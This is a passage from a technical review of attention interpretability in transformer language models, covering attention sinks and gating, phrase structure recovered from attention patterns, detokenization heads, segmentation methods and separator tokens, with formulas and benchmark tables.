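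There is stronger evidence that gates reduce attention to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2025 result for a 15-billion-parameter model, in which a separate gate for each head cut average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, while one gate score shared by all heads left it at 30.1 percent. (The 46.0 percent that Sun and colleagues report for their ungated model isn't comparable, because it counts heads, not attention.) Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models with the Pythia-410M architecture and found that gating cut attention to the first token from 8.4 to 1.3 percent. Gating had no such effect in the million-parameter models of Rizwan and colleagues, which may be too small. Changing a model's attention after its original training can also reduce attention to the first token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention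 via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 was trained further to use fewer attention connections, attention to the first token fell to about zero from layer 5 onward.

Learned sinks are less effective at removing the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried one in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, where it absorbed much of the attention mass in some heads without fully removing the first-token sink. Fu and colleagues note that the first token also receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, despite its learned sink.

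Methods for reading attention in older models apply only partly to models with a learned sink or a gate. With a learned sink, the weights on real tokens add up to less than one, so column sums can't be compared with those from Mistral-7B unless the analyst knows how much the sink absorbed. With a gate, the raw map is easier to read, and a rule that always drops the first column may discard an ordinary token. But the map no longer shows how strongly a head contributed. When the gate is nearly closed, a row still sums to one and may concentrate on one word, even though the head passes on almost nothing from that word.

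Kim and colleagues offer a correction in their analysis of training gradients. They multiply each weight by κ[t], a number between 0 and 1 for how far the gate at position t is open, before adding up the column:

M_eff[s] = Σ A[t,s] κ[t], with the sum running over all positions t from s to n

The gate scales the head's output in the same way, so this effective mass is also closer to what a token contributes when the model runs. Computing it requires the gate values, which a plot of attention weights doesn't show. Accumulated attention mass is even more limited in designs such as Kimi K3, where it can describe at most 24 of the 93 layers because the other 69 replace softmax attention with a fixed-size running state.

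## Phrases and segments in the shape of attention matrices

Column sums show how much attention each token receives. Researchers have mostly looked for phrases by comparing rows, because neighbouring words in a phrase often attend to the same place. They can check the results against sentences in which linguists have marked every phrase. A close match would mean that attention carries information about grammar, but it would not show that the model relies on that information.

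### Diagonals, blocks and balustrades

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, examined the encoders of translation models for English, French and German. The encoder is the half of the model that reads the source sentence, and it has no causal mask. Each encoder had six layers of 16 heads, and they plotted all 96 attention matrices for ten sentences per language pair. Most heads put nearly all of a token's attention on a single position, and a head usually kept the same pattern from sentence to sentence.

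The simplest pattern, common in the first layer, was a diagonal line, which forms when each token attends to itself or to a neighbour at a fixed distance. The most frequent pattern, in about two thirds of the heads, was a series of short vertical bars, each marking a run of consecutive tokens that attend to the same position. Mareček and Rosa called this pattern a balustrade because the bars resemble the posts of a stair railing. The tokens in a run often formed a phrase, such as a noun with its determiner or a clause between two commas. Long runs often attended to a punctuation mark or a conjunction. About a fifth of the heads showed no clear pattern.

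*Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports rectangular blocks in the attention matrices of language models. In one layer of XLNet, a 2019 model that attends in both directions, the words within "the price of plastics" had similar rows, as did the words within "took off in 1987". A block away from the diagonal means that the words of a phrase attend to the same tokens outside it.

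A column sum discards where the attention came from, so accumulated attention largely hides a balustrade. If the five tokens of a phrase all attend to the comma after it, the head adds five units to the comma's column and nothing to the phrase's own columns. This may partly explain why the attention profile that Maiorca and colleagues found to be shared across models aligns only weakly with syntax.

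### From balustrades to a parse tree

To test whether the runs really are phrases, Mareček and Rosa converted them into constituency trees. Such a tree divides a sentence into phrases, each phrase into smaller phrases, and so on down to single words. Their procedure uses no knowledge of grammar:

1. In each row, keep the largest attention weight and set the others to zero.
2. Treat every run of consecutive tokens with the same remaining target as a candidate phrase.
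3. Score the run in each head by its average remaining weight, and add up the scores from all heads that contain the same run.
4. Divide by the average score of candidates of the same length, because short runs are more common and would otherwise count for too much.

The score before the last step is

w′[a,b] = Σ_h (1 / (b − a + 1)) · Σ_t A_h[t, s_h]

Here a and b are the first and last tokens of the run, h ranges over the heads that contain it, t goes from a to b, and s_h is the position that the run attends to in head h. If three tokens attend to their shared target with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one head, that head contributes their average, 0.8. A second head with the same run and an average of 0.6 raises the total to 1.4. If the average three-token candidate scores 0.7, the final weight w is 2.

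Candidates from different heads can overlap in ways that no tree allows. Mareček and Rosa therefore used the CKY algorithm, a standard parsing method that finds the best set of phrases that fit together. Each single token starts with a score of 1. For every longer span, the algorithm tries each position k at which the span could split in two and keeps the best:

s[a,b] = max over k of (s[a,k] + s[k+1,b] + w[a,k] + w[k+1,b]) / 4

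It works up from pairs of tokens to the whole sentence, then follows the best splits back down to produce the tree.

They compared the trees for 1,000 sentences per language with those of the Stanford Parser, a program trained on annotated sentences. Precision is the share of extracted phrases that do not cross any phrase in the parser's tree, and recall is the share of the parser's phrases that do not cross any extracted phrase. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the F1 scores.

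| Source language | Best balanced tree | Untrained model | Trained model, by target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.8 (German), 32.6 (French) |
| German | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 (English), 43.6 (French) |
| French | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9 (English), 44.2 (German) |

Trees extracted from the trained encoders scored about 6 to 13 points higher than the best balanced tree, which is built by repeatedly halving the sentence. Untrained encoders did worse than balanced trees, so the gain comes from training, not the tree-building procedure. The extracted trees also contain clear errors. In one, "have been damaged" is grouped together but is joined to its subject, "their plants", only at the root.

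Balanced trees are a weak comparison for English, however. Mareček and Rosa attribute the low English scores mainly to the strongly right-branching trees of the English annotation, in which each phrase tends to consist of one word followed by a longer phrase. They did not test a tree that always branches right, so their figures do not show whether balustrades capture more English grammar than that rule does.

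Selecting heads raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, though Mareček and Rosa consider the gain somewhat inflated by overtuning. They added heads one at a time, using 100 parsed sentences to find the most useful, and ended up with 18 to 32 of the 96. A third of the selected heads were in the first layer, where diagonals and short bars are most common.

The procedure would need changes for a language model with a first-token sink. In a head where most tokens give the first token their largest weight, the first step would turn nearly the whole text into one run.

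### Splitting where neighbouring rows differ

Kim and colleagues compared whole rows instead of looking for a shared target. They assumed that two neighbouring words belong to the same phrase if they distribute their attention similarly. For each word, they took its row from one head, or the average row over all heads in a layer. They averaged the rows of words that the tokenizer had split. One of their measures of the difference between two rows P and Q was the Jensen-Shannon distance:

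d(P,Q) = √( ½ Σ P[s] log(P[s]/M[s]) + ½ Σ Q[s] log(Q[s]/M[s]) ), where M = (P + Q)/2 and the sums run over all positions s

The distance is zero for identical rows and largest when the two words attend to entirely different positions. A sentence of n words has n − 1 such distances. The method splits the sentence at the largest one, then splits each part at its own largest distance, and continues until only single words remain.

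Take "The dog chased cats" with made-up distances:

| Gap | Distance | Distance with added bias |
|---|---|---|
| The / dog | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| dog / chased | 0.38 | 0.605 |
| chased / cats | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Without the bias, the largest distance is 0.42, so the first split separates "cats" from "The dog chased". The distances within the remaining three words are 0.10 and 0.38, so the second split, at the larger one, separates "The dog" from "chased". The tree is (((The dog) chased) cats). It contains the noun phrase "The dog" but not the verb phrase "chased cats".

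The bias in the last column encodes the right-branching tendency of English. Kim and colleagues added to each distance a term that is largest at the first gap and falls to zero at the last:

d̂[i] = d[i] + λ · mean(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here i is the gap's position, m is the number of gaps, and they set λ to 1.5. In the example, the mean distance is 0.30, so the three terms are 0.45, 0.225 and 0. The largest distance is now in the middle, so the method produces the correct tree, ((The dog) (chased cats)), but the correction came from a rule about English rather than from the attention weights.

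### How much a right-branching tree explains

Kim and colleagues tested eight models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news sentences that linguists annotated by hand. For each model, they used the layer, head and distance measure that had worked best on a separate annotated set. A tree that always branches to the right scored 39.4. Without the bias, the models scored between 32.4 and 40.1, and only XLNet-base did better than the right-branching tree. With the bias, they scored between 41.3 and 48.3.

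The higher scores also have to be compared with 39.4. If attention contained no information and all distances were equal, the bias would make the first gap of every span the largest, so the method would split off one word at a time from the left and produce exactly the right-branching tree. Attention therefore adds 2 to 9 points to what the bias achieves alone.

The bias adds less on MNLI, a second set with shorter sentences and automatically generated trees. The right-branching tree scored 51.9 there, and the best model without the bias scored 49.1. With the bias, results that used attention ranged from 51.7 to 53.9.

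The scores for individual phrase types are more informative. The table shows each tree's F1 on the Penn Treebank and the percentage of phrases it recovered for each of four types.

| | F1 | Noun phrases | Adverb phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 39.4 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 68% |
| Untrained XLNet-base attention | 20.1 | 25% | 26% | 14% | 11% |
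| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 56% | 68% | 26% | 35% |
| XLNet-base with bias | 48.3 | 53% | 74% | 50% | 62% |

XLNet-base and the right-branching tree have nearly the same F1 but recover different phrases. XLNet-base's attention recovers more than twice as many noun phrases as the tree, but far fewer verb phrases and subordinate clauses, which in English often run to the end of the sentence. This is good evidence that the similarity of neighbouring rows reflects short phrases, but much weaker evidence that it reflects the structure of whole sentences.

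The models' internal vectors contain more of that structure. Kim and colleagues trained a linear layer on annotated trees to read distances from XLNet's vectors, and the layer scored 65.1. The same layer on an untrained XLNet scored 41.2, so some of that 65.1 comes from the training on trees.

In models with a causal mask, the method also has an unintended bias toward right-branching trees. When attention is even, as in the five-token example above, the Jensen-Shannon distances between neighbouring rows start at 0.46, 0.36 and 0.31 and keep falling, so a model with no knowledge of grammar would produce a perfect right-branching tree. Kim and colleagues' untrained baseline cannot show this bias, because XLNet attends in both directions.

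The mask could explain part of the 49.1 on MNLI, from a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 medium. That head recovered 61 percent of verb phrases but only 32 percent of noun phrases, and the right-branching tree similarly recovered 75 percent of verb phrases and 28 percent of noun phrases. The mask poorly explains the results of the same model's best head on the Penn Treebank, which recovered 51 percent of noun phrases and 21 percent of verb phrases.

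*Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) applied the method with the bias to every head of BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. The best BERT head scored 39.47, compared with 39.46 for the right-branching tree, and the best RoBERTa head scored 39.60. A head could reach this level without any grammatical information. In a pure diagonal head, neighbouring words attend to different positions, so all distances are maximal and the bias determines the whole tree. Kim and colleagues had obtained 42.3 from BERT by averaging the heads of one layer, so grammatical information seems to be spread over several heads.

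Some heads still recovered particular phrase types much better than the right-branching tree did. The best BERT head for noun phrases recovered 46 percent of them, against the tree's 25 percent, and the best head for prepositional phrases recovered 57 percent, against the tree's 42 percent. Luo picked a different head for each type after seeing the scores, so no single head achieved all these scores.

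Luo also tested whether the heads with higher tree scores affect the model's performance. In BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions, disabling the seven lowest-scoring heads in every layer left accuracy above 80 percent. Disabling the seven highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy by over 10 points more. In RoBERTa on the same task, disabling up to six heads per layer hurt performance more when they were the lowest-scoring ones. The BERT result can't be attributed to grammar alone, because disabling those heads also removes everything else they do.

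Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* that choosing heads with annotated sentences is a form of supervision. They instead ranked heads by how coherent the phrases in each head's best tree were, which requires no annotation. A head that sends every token to one position would rank first, because all its rows are identical and every phrase looks perfectly coherent. Rewarding differences between adjacent phrases had the opposite effect and favored diagonal heads. Li and colleagues balanced the two effects by giving longer spans more weight. Their parser beat earlier parsers when those had no annotated sentences for tuning, but it did not beat the best earlier parser when that one had them.

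Estimates of how many heads are "syntactic" also depend on the baseline. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) lists estimates ranging from 0–8 percent to 46 percent of heads. The lowest estimate comes from a study of links between individual words, which counted a head as syntactic only if its tree beat the baseline of a right-branching chain.

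### Heads that join the pieces of a word

The smallest groups in attention matrices are words that the tokenizer has split. A model has to combine their pieces before it can use their meaning, a process called detokenization. For these groups, researchers know exactly which tokens belong together.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* looks for heads that do this in GPT-2's first layer, without running the model on any text. It splits the attention score into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions or on both. The token part can rank all 50,257 vocabulary entries by how strongly a given token attends to them. For "iens" in head 7, the top two entries are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position parts favour nearby tokens, so the head attends most to a matching piece just before the current one.

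To compare heads, the paper measures how well each head's token part identifies pairs of tokens that often occur next to each other in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1, which attends more to copies of the current token, scored 0.40. The measure treats frequent pairs as units, and many are names such as "Peter Jackson". But pairs such as "of the" are also common, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a head groups tokens into words.

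Attention between two pieces of a word does not guarantee that the model forms the word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tested this in Llama 2-7B with words that are single tokens but can also be split. For example, the study fed the model "poor" as "po" and "or", then compared the vector at the last piece in a late layer with the vector for the whole word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

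They then ran the model on the failed split and replaced the attention output at "or" in the second layer with the output from the successful split. Across 6,409 such pairs, this replacement moved the late vector 53 percent of the way to the successful word. In a comparable test, it moved split words by 50.8 percent and ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" by 6.2 percent. Three of the layer's heads accounted for most of the effect, almost entirely through the value vectors of the first piece. Exchanging the attention weights changed almost nothing, but the weights could still matter, since exchanging them has no effect when a head attends to the first piece equally strongly in both runs.

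Other pairs shared their first piece. For example, the model combined "fo" + "lder" well (0.94) but not "fo" + "od" (0.51). The attention outputs in such pairs were nearly the same, and swapping them closed only 1 percent of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward outputs closed 53 percent. An attention map of the second layer would therefore show much the same link in "folder" and "food", although the model recovers only "folder".

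One head can also link several unrelated kinds of tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built for browsing a head's attention over many texts. They used it on an early head of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied this head because it measures line width by attending from one newline to the one before. They found that it also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776", since the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit.

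As a check, Luger and colleagues reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. They treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because directions with large variation may not affect the attention score. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in its attention patterns. Adding up this head's attention mixes parts of words, parts of years and line breaks, so a reader can't tell from a token's high total which kind of link produced it.

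### Segmenting text by attention

Some researchers have used the column sums of attention matrices to divide text into longer units. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found that heads in BERT's last layers attend mostly to full stops and commas. They summed each column, divided each sum by the largest and kept the columns above a threshold. The remaining tokens divided the text into segments, and the researchers suggest this as a practical way to segment text.

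As evidence, Halevi and colleagues report that a head's output vectors are more similar within these segments than between them. But if the tokens of a segment attend to the same separator, their outputs will be similar just because they are nearly the same mixture of values. Halevi and colleagues also report that over a third of the most similar pairs in the last layer lie within one sentence, although each text has three or four sentences. A preference for nearby tokens would produce some of this, because neighbours usually share a sentence. They show the segments on examples but don't test them on a segmentation benchmark, and a program that cuts at punctuation would find many of the same boundaries.

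Methods that save computation on long texts rely on the stronger assumption that important tokens come in contiguous stretches. Sparse attention computes only some of the attention weights, and such stretches make it easier to choose which ones. Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, divide the text into chunks of varying length, estimate which chunks matter to each other, and compute attention only for tokens in the chunks estimated to matter most.

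A small network finds the chunk boundaries, and its training labels come from accumulated attention. At each position, Xiong and colleagues add up the attention that later tokens give to the four tokens on the left and to the four on the right. They average both sums over the later tokens and take the ratio

r = (larger sum + 0.001) / (smaller sum + 0.001)

A high ratio counts as evidence for a boundary. The ratio compares only how much attention two windows receive, so it shows no boundary between them when the amounts are equal, even if the attention comes from entirely different tokens. A single token with very high mass raises the ratio at all eight positions where it falls in one of the windows, even in the middle of a phrase.

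Xiong and colleagues also prove that their method finds most of the important tokens, assuming that importance varies much less within a segment than between segments and that each segment is either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant to a query. If segments have m tokens and the predicted boundaries are off by at most δ tokens, the method finds at least a fraction 1 − 2δ/m of the important tokens. For segments of 20 tokens and boundaries off by up to two, that is at least 80 percent. The proof doesn't establish that attention meets these assumptions.

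The experiments give indirect support. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.7 with full attention and 31.8 when the method kept an eighth of the tokens. Without the flexible boundaries, it scored 28.0. Chunks that follow the attention pattern evidently work better than chunks that ignore it, but they could do so without being phrases or sentences.

### Boundaries found by removing the preceding text

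*Right Reset* (Vegeto, 2026) finds boundaries without using attention weights. It deletes all the text before a possible boundary and reruns the model on the next 24 tokens. If the vectors at those tokens hardly change, they depend little on the deleted text, so the position is a good place to cut.

Vegeto tested this on 60 texts, each made by joining three to six short documents on similar topics, separated only by a space. Using Qwen3-4B, the method recovered 47.7 percent of the documents as clean units, defined as units that contained at least 90 percent of one document and little else. Splitting the texts where a separate embedding model showed a change in meaning recovered 25.9 percent.

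Another method used attention mass from the same layer of Qwen3-4B, placing boundaries where the following tokens gave little attention to the text before them. This score and two based on differences between the layer's vectors each recovered 19.0 percent or less. Vegeto's attention score includes sinks, so a head that puts most of its weight on the first token appears to depend heavily on the earlier text, even when it takes almost nothing from it. Removing the sinks first might narrow the gap, but Vegeto does not report testing this.

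A second test on ordinary books and technical texts compared how much a model's predictions changed when the text before a chosen boundary was deleted. Attention mass was the best of ten simpler scores in five of six models. In Gemma 4 E4B, its margin was close to that of prefix removal (0.396 against 0.450), but in Qwen3-4B it was 0.094, against 0.404 for prefix removal. The test favours prefix removal because it scores boundaries by the same deletion that prefix removal uses to find them.

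The advantage also depends on the text. On 50 Wikipedia articles, where sentence breaks and changes of topic were still visible, prefix removal and the embedding method had nearly identical error scores of 0.338 and 0.340. Making no cuts scored 0.304, which is better than either.

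## Separators and later sinks as markers of spans

Commas and full stops often receive more attention than the words around them, as in the BERT heads that Halevi and colleagues used to segment text. In a language model with a causal mask, a punctuation mark could organise a span in two ways. It could collect information from the text before it, so that later tokens can attend to one position instead of a whole clause. Or it could mark the text after it by adding the same vector to every token that attends to it. Later layers could then use that vector to group those tokens.

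Either mechanism would give the punctuation mark a high column sum, but the two would differ in the mark's own row of the attention matrix and in its value vector. To summarise a clause, the mark has to attend to the clause, and its value vector has to change when the clause changes. To tag later tokens, it only needs a value vector large enough to affect them, and that vector could be the same in every text. The mark might also do neither and absorb surplus attention, as the first token does, and its value vector would then be close to zero.

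### Keeping only the separators

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a maths problem and found that separators such as commas and full stops received more attention than nouns and verbs. They inferred that the model compresses each segment of text into the separator at its end. To test this, they let each token attend only to the first three tokens, the most recent tokens and all earlier separators (nine kinds). They did not retrain the model, so any summarising it did came from its original training.

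The table compares this with full attention and with two other restrictions that use a similar amount of memory. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Earlier tokens the model can attend to | Memory used on GSM8K | GSM8K score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8 | 65.7 |
| First three, separators, last 256 | 47% | 77.2 | 64.7 |
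| First three, every fourth token, last 256 | 49% | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| First few, last 380 | 48% | 70.9 | 63.4 |

Separators preserved the scores better than the same amount of other text did. The choice of separators also mattered. Keeping four kinds instead of nine gave a GSM8K score of 76.7 at 38 percent of the memory, while keeping only two lowered it to 70.7 at 36 percent. At roughly equal memory, keeping all nine kinds also did slightly better than H2O (76.3) and SnapKV (76.5). Selecting tokens by type alone therefore worked at least as well as two rules based on attention weights.

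It is less clear that the separators contain summaries. Both tests put worked examples before the question, eight for GSM8K and five for MMLU. The model could still read 256 tokens in full, which is usually enough for a school maths problem and its solution, so the separators mostly stood in for the examples. The model may have needed the separators only to see how the examples were laid out, not what they were about.

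Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it, which is a better test of content. Their method succeeded in most settings, and they conclude that the separators had stored the sentence, because the model had discarded the sentence's other tokens. But in the Llama version, the first two and last two layers kept full attention and had direct access to the hidden sentence. The other version used a small model they had trained with the restriction, and its first and last layers also had full attention, so neither version shows that the information passed through the separators.

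Chen and colleagues suggest why ordinary models would summarise at separators. In their account, separators are so frequent in training text that other tokens come to attend to them strongly, and tokens with high mutual attention take in more of each other's information. With a causal mask, however, attention isn't mutual. Later tokens attend to the comma, which raises its column sum, but the comma gathers information only through its own row. A high column sum therefore shows how much later tokens weight the comma, but not what the comma took from the clause before it.

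### Training models to use separators

A model can learn to summarise at separators if training forces it to. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch on about 300 billion tokens under the same kind of restriction. They tested it on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. The standard model got 33.3 percent right. Accuracy was 29.0 percent with separators and the last 64 tokens visible, and 33.2 percent with separators and the last 128. Without the separators, a model that saw the last 64 tokens reached 26.7 percent.

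An existing model can adapt to the restriction quickly. After 500 steps of further training with it, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 56.0 on GSM8K, compared with 54.4 for the original with full attention. The original had no further training, so the small gain may be unrelated to separators. The instruction-tuned version needed only 200 steps, and did nearly as well with none. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that its internal vectors already suit the method better. The base model's need for more training suggests that spontaneous use of separators varies even between two versions of one model.

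In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) gave models an artificial marker at the end of every sentence, in addition to the normal punctuation. In one set of experiments, they left the models' weights unchanged and put the marker in the prompt's worked examples, and the models continued the pattern in their own answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MATH contains harder maths problems, and DROP asks questions that require combining facts from a paragraph.

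| | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +5.5 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | +4.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | +1.8 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +4.0 |

Markers at random places helped a little, and the same number at sentence ends helped clearly more. Markers at fixed intervals worked best every 32 to 64 tokens, a range that Liu and colleagues say covers typical sentence lengths in their data. Of the other symbols they tried, only distinctive, meaningless ones improved every task tested, while an extra full stop or newline gave mixed results.

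In the other set, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on text that contained the marker. This model beat a version trained on the same text without markers on all seven benchmarks, including by 5.8 points on DROP and 2.4 on GSM8K. A third version, trained with ten "pause" tokens placed without regard to sentence structure, did better still on DROP, GSM8K and MATH, but worse than ordinary training on two tests of knowledge. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from the extra positions, which give the model more room to compute. The model trained with markers also needed them in its input. Without them, its GSM8K score fell from 74.9 to 71.4, below the 72.5 of ordinary training.

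Liu and colleagues measured attention from the last token of each sentence and found that the markers received much more than the average token, and more than ordinary punctuation. They describe the markers as anchors that the model uses to organise information. The attention pattern is consistent with this, but the markers could also attract attention because they are conspicuous, and they acknowledge that a causal analysis is still missing. The result also does not transfer to ordinary commas and full stops, because these models had either been trained on the marker or had just seen it demonstrated several times.

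### What function tokens contain

One can also look for a summary in the token itself, without using attention weights. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's internal vectors. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and gave it to a copy of the model that they had trained to write out the text before that token. Their score is

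C[s] = −log P(tokens 1 to s − 1 | combined vector of token s)

A lower score means that the copy assigns a higher probability to the true text, so the token's vectors contain more information about that text. On Wikipedia text, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined. Nouns consistently had some of the highest scores.

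This is better evidence of gathering than a column sum, because it concerns what the token holds. The result probably occurs because the model predicts the next word from the current token's vector. After "the" it has to predict a noun or adjective, which requires knowing the topic. If so, the context at "the" may serve mainly the next prediction, and later tokens need not attend to it. The trained copy can also pick up information that the original model never uses.

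Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from the input of four models. They tested the models on MMLU without worked examples and on BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated book text. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and". In the last column, GPT-4o chose which stopwords and punctuation to delete and was told to preserve the meaning. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

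| | Original | No punctuation | No stopwords | Neither | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| **BABILong-4k** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
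| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU but by three to five on BABILong, where the model has to keep track of much more text. One would expect this difference if punctuation helps to store context. Deleting stopwords lowered MMLU scores more, by three to six and a half points. Deleting only the articles usually lowered scores by a point or two, but left Llama-3-8B's BABILong score unchanged.

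The deletions remove whatever the tokens stored, but they also remove grammatical information and leave text unlike anything common in training. Words such as "in" and "to" can also carry part of a fact, so losing them could also explain the harm. GPT-4o's more careful deletions were meant to rule out this explanation, but on BABILong they hurt Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. Razzhigaev and colleagues also report no control in which they delete equally many nouns or verbs, so the results show that models do worse on text without function tokens, but not that these tokens matter more than others.

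### A separator that tags the tokens after it

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that sinks inside a text instead mark the tokens that follow them, through a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish. A sink catches the attention of a run of later tokens, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. The tagged tokens then continue through the residual stream, where a later layer can identify them.

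They demonstrate the idea with a small task. The model receives a list of numbers containing one separator and has to output the average of the numbers after it. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Every token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. A number x starts as (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −g), where g is the tag strength.

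In the first layer, queries and keys are simply these starting vectors, so the attention score between two tokens is their dot product. A number's score with the separator is x·0 + (−1)(−g) = g, whatever the number is. Its score with another number y is xy + 1. If the separator is at position p, a later number at position t gives it the attention weight

A[t,p] = exp(g) / (exp(g) + Σ exp(x[t]x[s] + 1)), with the sum running over all positions s from 1 to t except p

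Suppose all numbers are 1, so every competing score is 2. With three competing tokens and a tag strength of 5, the weight on the separator is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3e²), or about 0.87. This weight approaches 1 as the tag strength grows. The causal mask prevents numbers before the separator from attending to it.

The first layer's values contain only the tag coordinate with its sign reversed, so the separator's value is (0, g) and each number's is (0, 1). The head adds its weighted mixture of these values to the residual stream. A number after the separator gains a tag close to g, while a number before it gains exactly 1, which cancels its initial −1. The separator attends almost entirely to itself and gains g, which cancels its initial −g, so only the numbers after the separator end up with a large tag.

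In the second layer, the simplest version of the construction multiplies the last token's tag by each of the other tokens' tags to get the scores. Tagged tokens score high and untagged ones score about zero. The second layer's values contain only the number coordinate, so the output is a weighted average of the numbers that the last token attends to. The table shows the sequence 1, separator, 1, 1 going through both layers with a tag strength of 5.

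| Token | Weight on the separator, layer 1 | Tag after layer 1 | Weight from the last token, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.00 | under 0.001% |
| separator | 1.00 | 0.00 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 3.64 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 3.48 | 37% |

The model already ignores everything up to and including the separator. The two tagged numbers don't yet get equal weight, because the first has fewer competitors in layer 1 and so gets a slightly larger tag. The output is still correct because both numbers are 1. At a tag strength of 10 the split is about 51 to 49, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it becomes exactly even in the limit, for any numbers and any position of the separator.

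The example also shows how poorly accumulated attention can reflect such a grouping. In layer 1, the separator's column sum is 2.78, while the sums for the two numbers after it are 0.09 and 0.04. Ranking tokens by mass in that layer would put the span last, although the layer does nothing except mark it. The shared target would appear in the rows as one of Mareček and Rosa's balustrades. The span itself becomes visible only in layer 2, in the last token's row.

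Zhang and colleagues prove that certain weights make the model compute the average using catch, tag, release. They describe the mechanism as necessary for tasks like averaging, but their theorem doesn't rule out other solutions. A revised version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, says only that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges through training on it.

### Signs of tags in Phi-3

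Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a real language model, Phi-3 Medium. In one head of layer 3, two tokens inside the text acted as sinks for the tokens after them. The researchers coloured each token according to the two or three main directions of variation in the head's outputs, and tokens that attended to the same sink had similar colours. The inputs to the feed-forward part of layer 17 showed a similar grouping, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the model had used the tags.

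The first grouping is almost unavoidable because the tokens share a target, as in Halevi and colleagues' BERT segments. The grouping in layer 17 is more informative because it comes 14 layers later. But the tokens after one sink are also neighbours in the text and probably share a topic, so their vectors could be similar in layer 17 without any tag. Even if the tag survives to that layer, the colours can't show that a later head reads it.

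Zhang and colleagues tried to test its use by compressing the model with pruning methods, which set many of its weights to zero. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, keep only a scattered selection of weights. A third, OATS, also keeps a low-rank part, a compact matrix that captures a few dominant directions. In the averaging construction, the attention matrices have exactly this low-rank form, so Zhang and colleagues expected OATS to preserve the sinks and Wanda and SparseGPT to damage them.

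The attention maps were consistent with this in the heads shown. After each method had removed half of the model's weights, a head in layer 36 kept its sinks under OATS but lost one under Wanda and SparseGPT. Deleting the low-rank part of the attention matrices in layer 2 also removed the sinks from a head there. The researchers then gave the three compressed models MMLU questions with zero to five worked examples, because they expected tags to help a model keep the examples apart. The models scored about the same without examples. As examples were added, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve.

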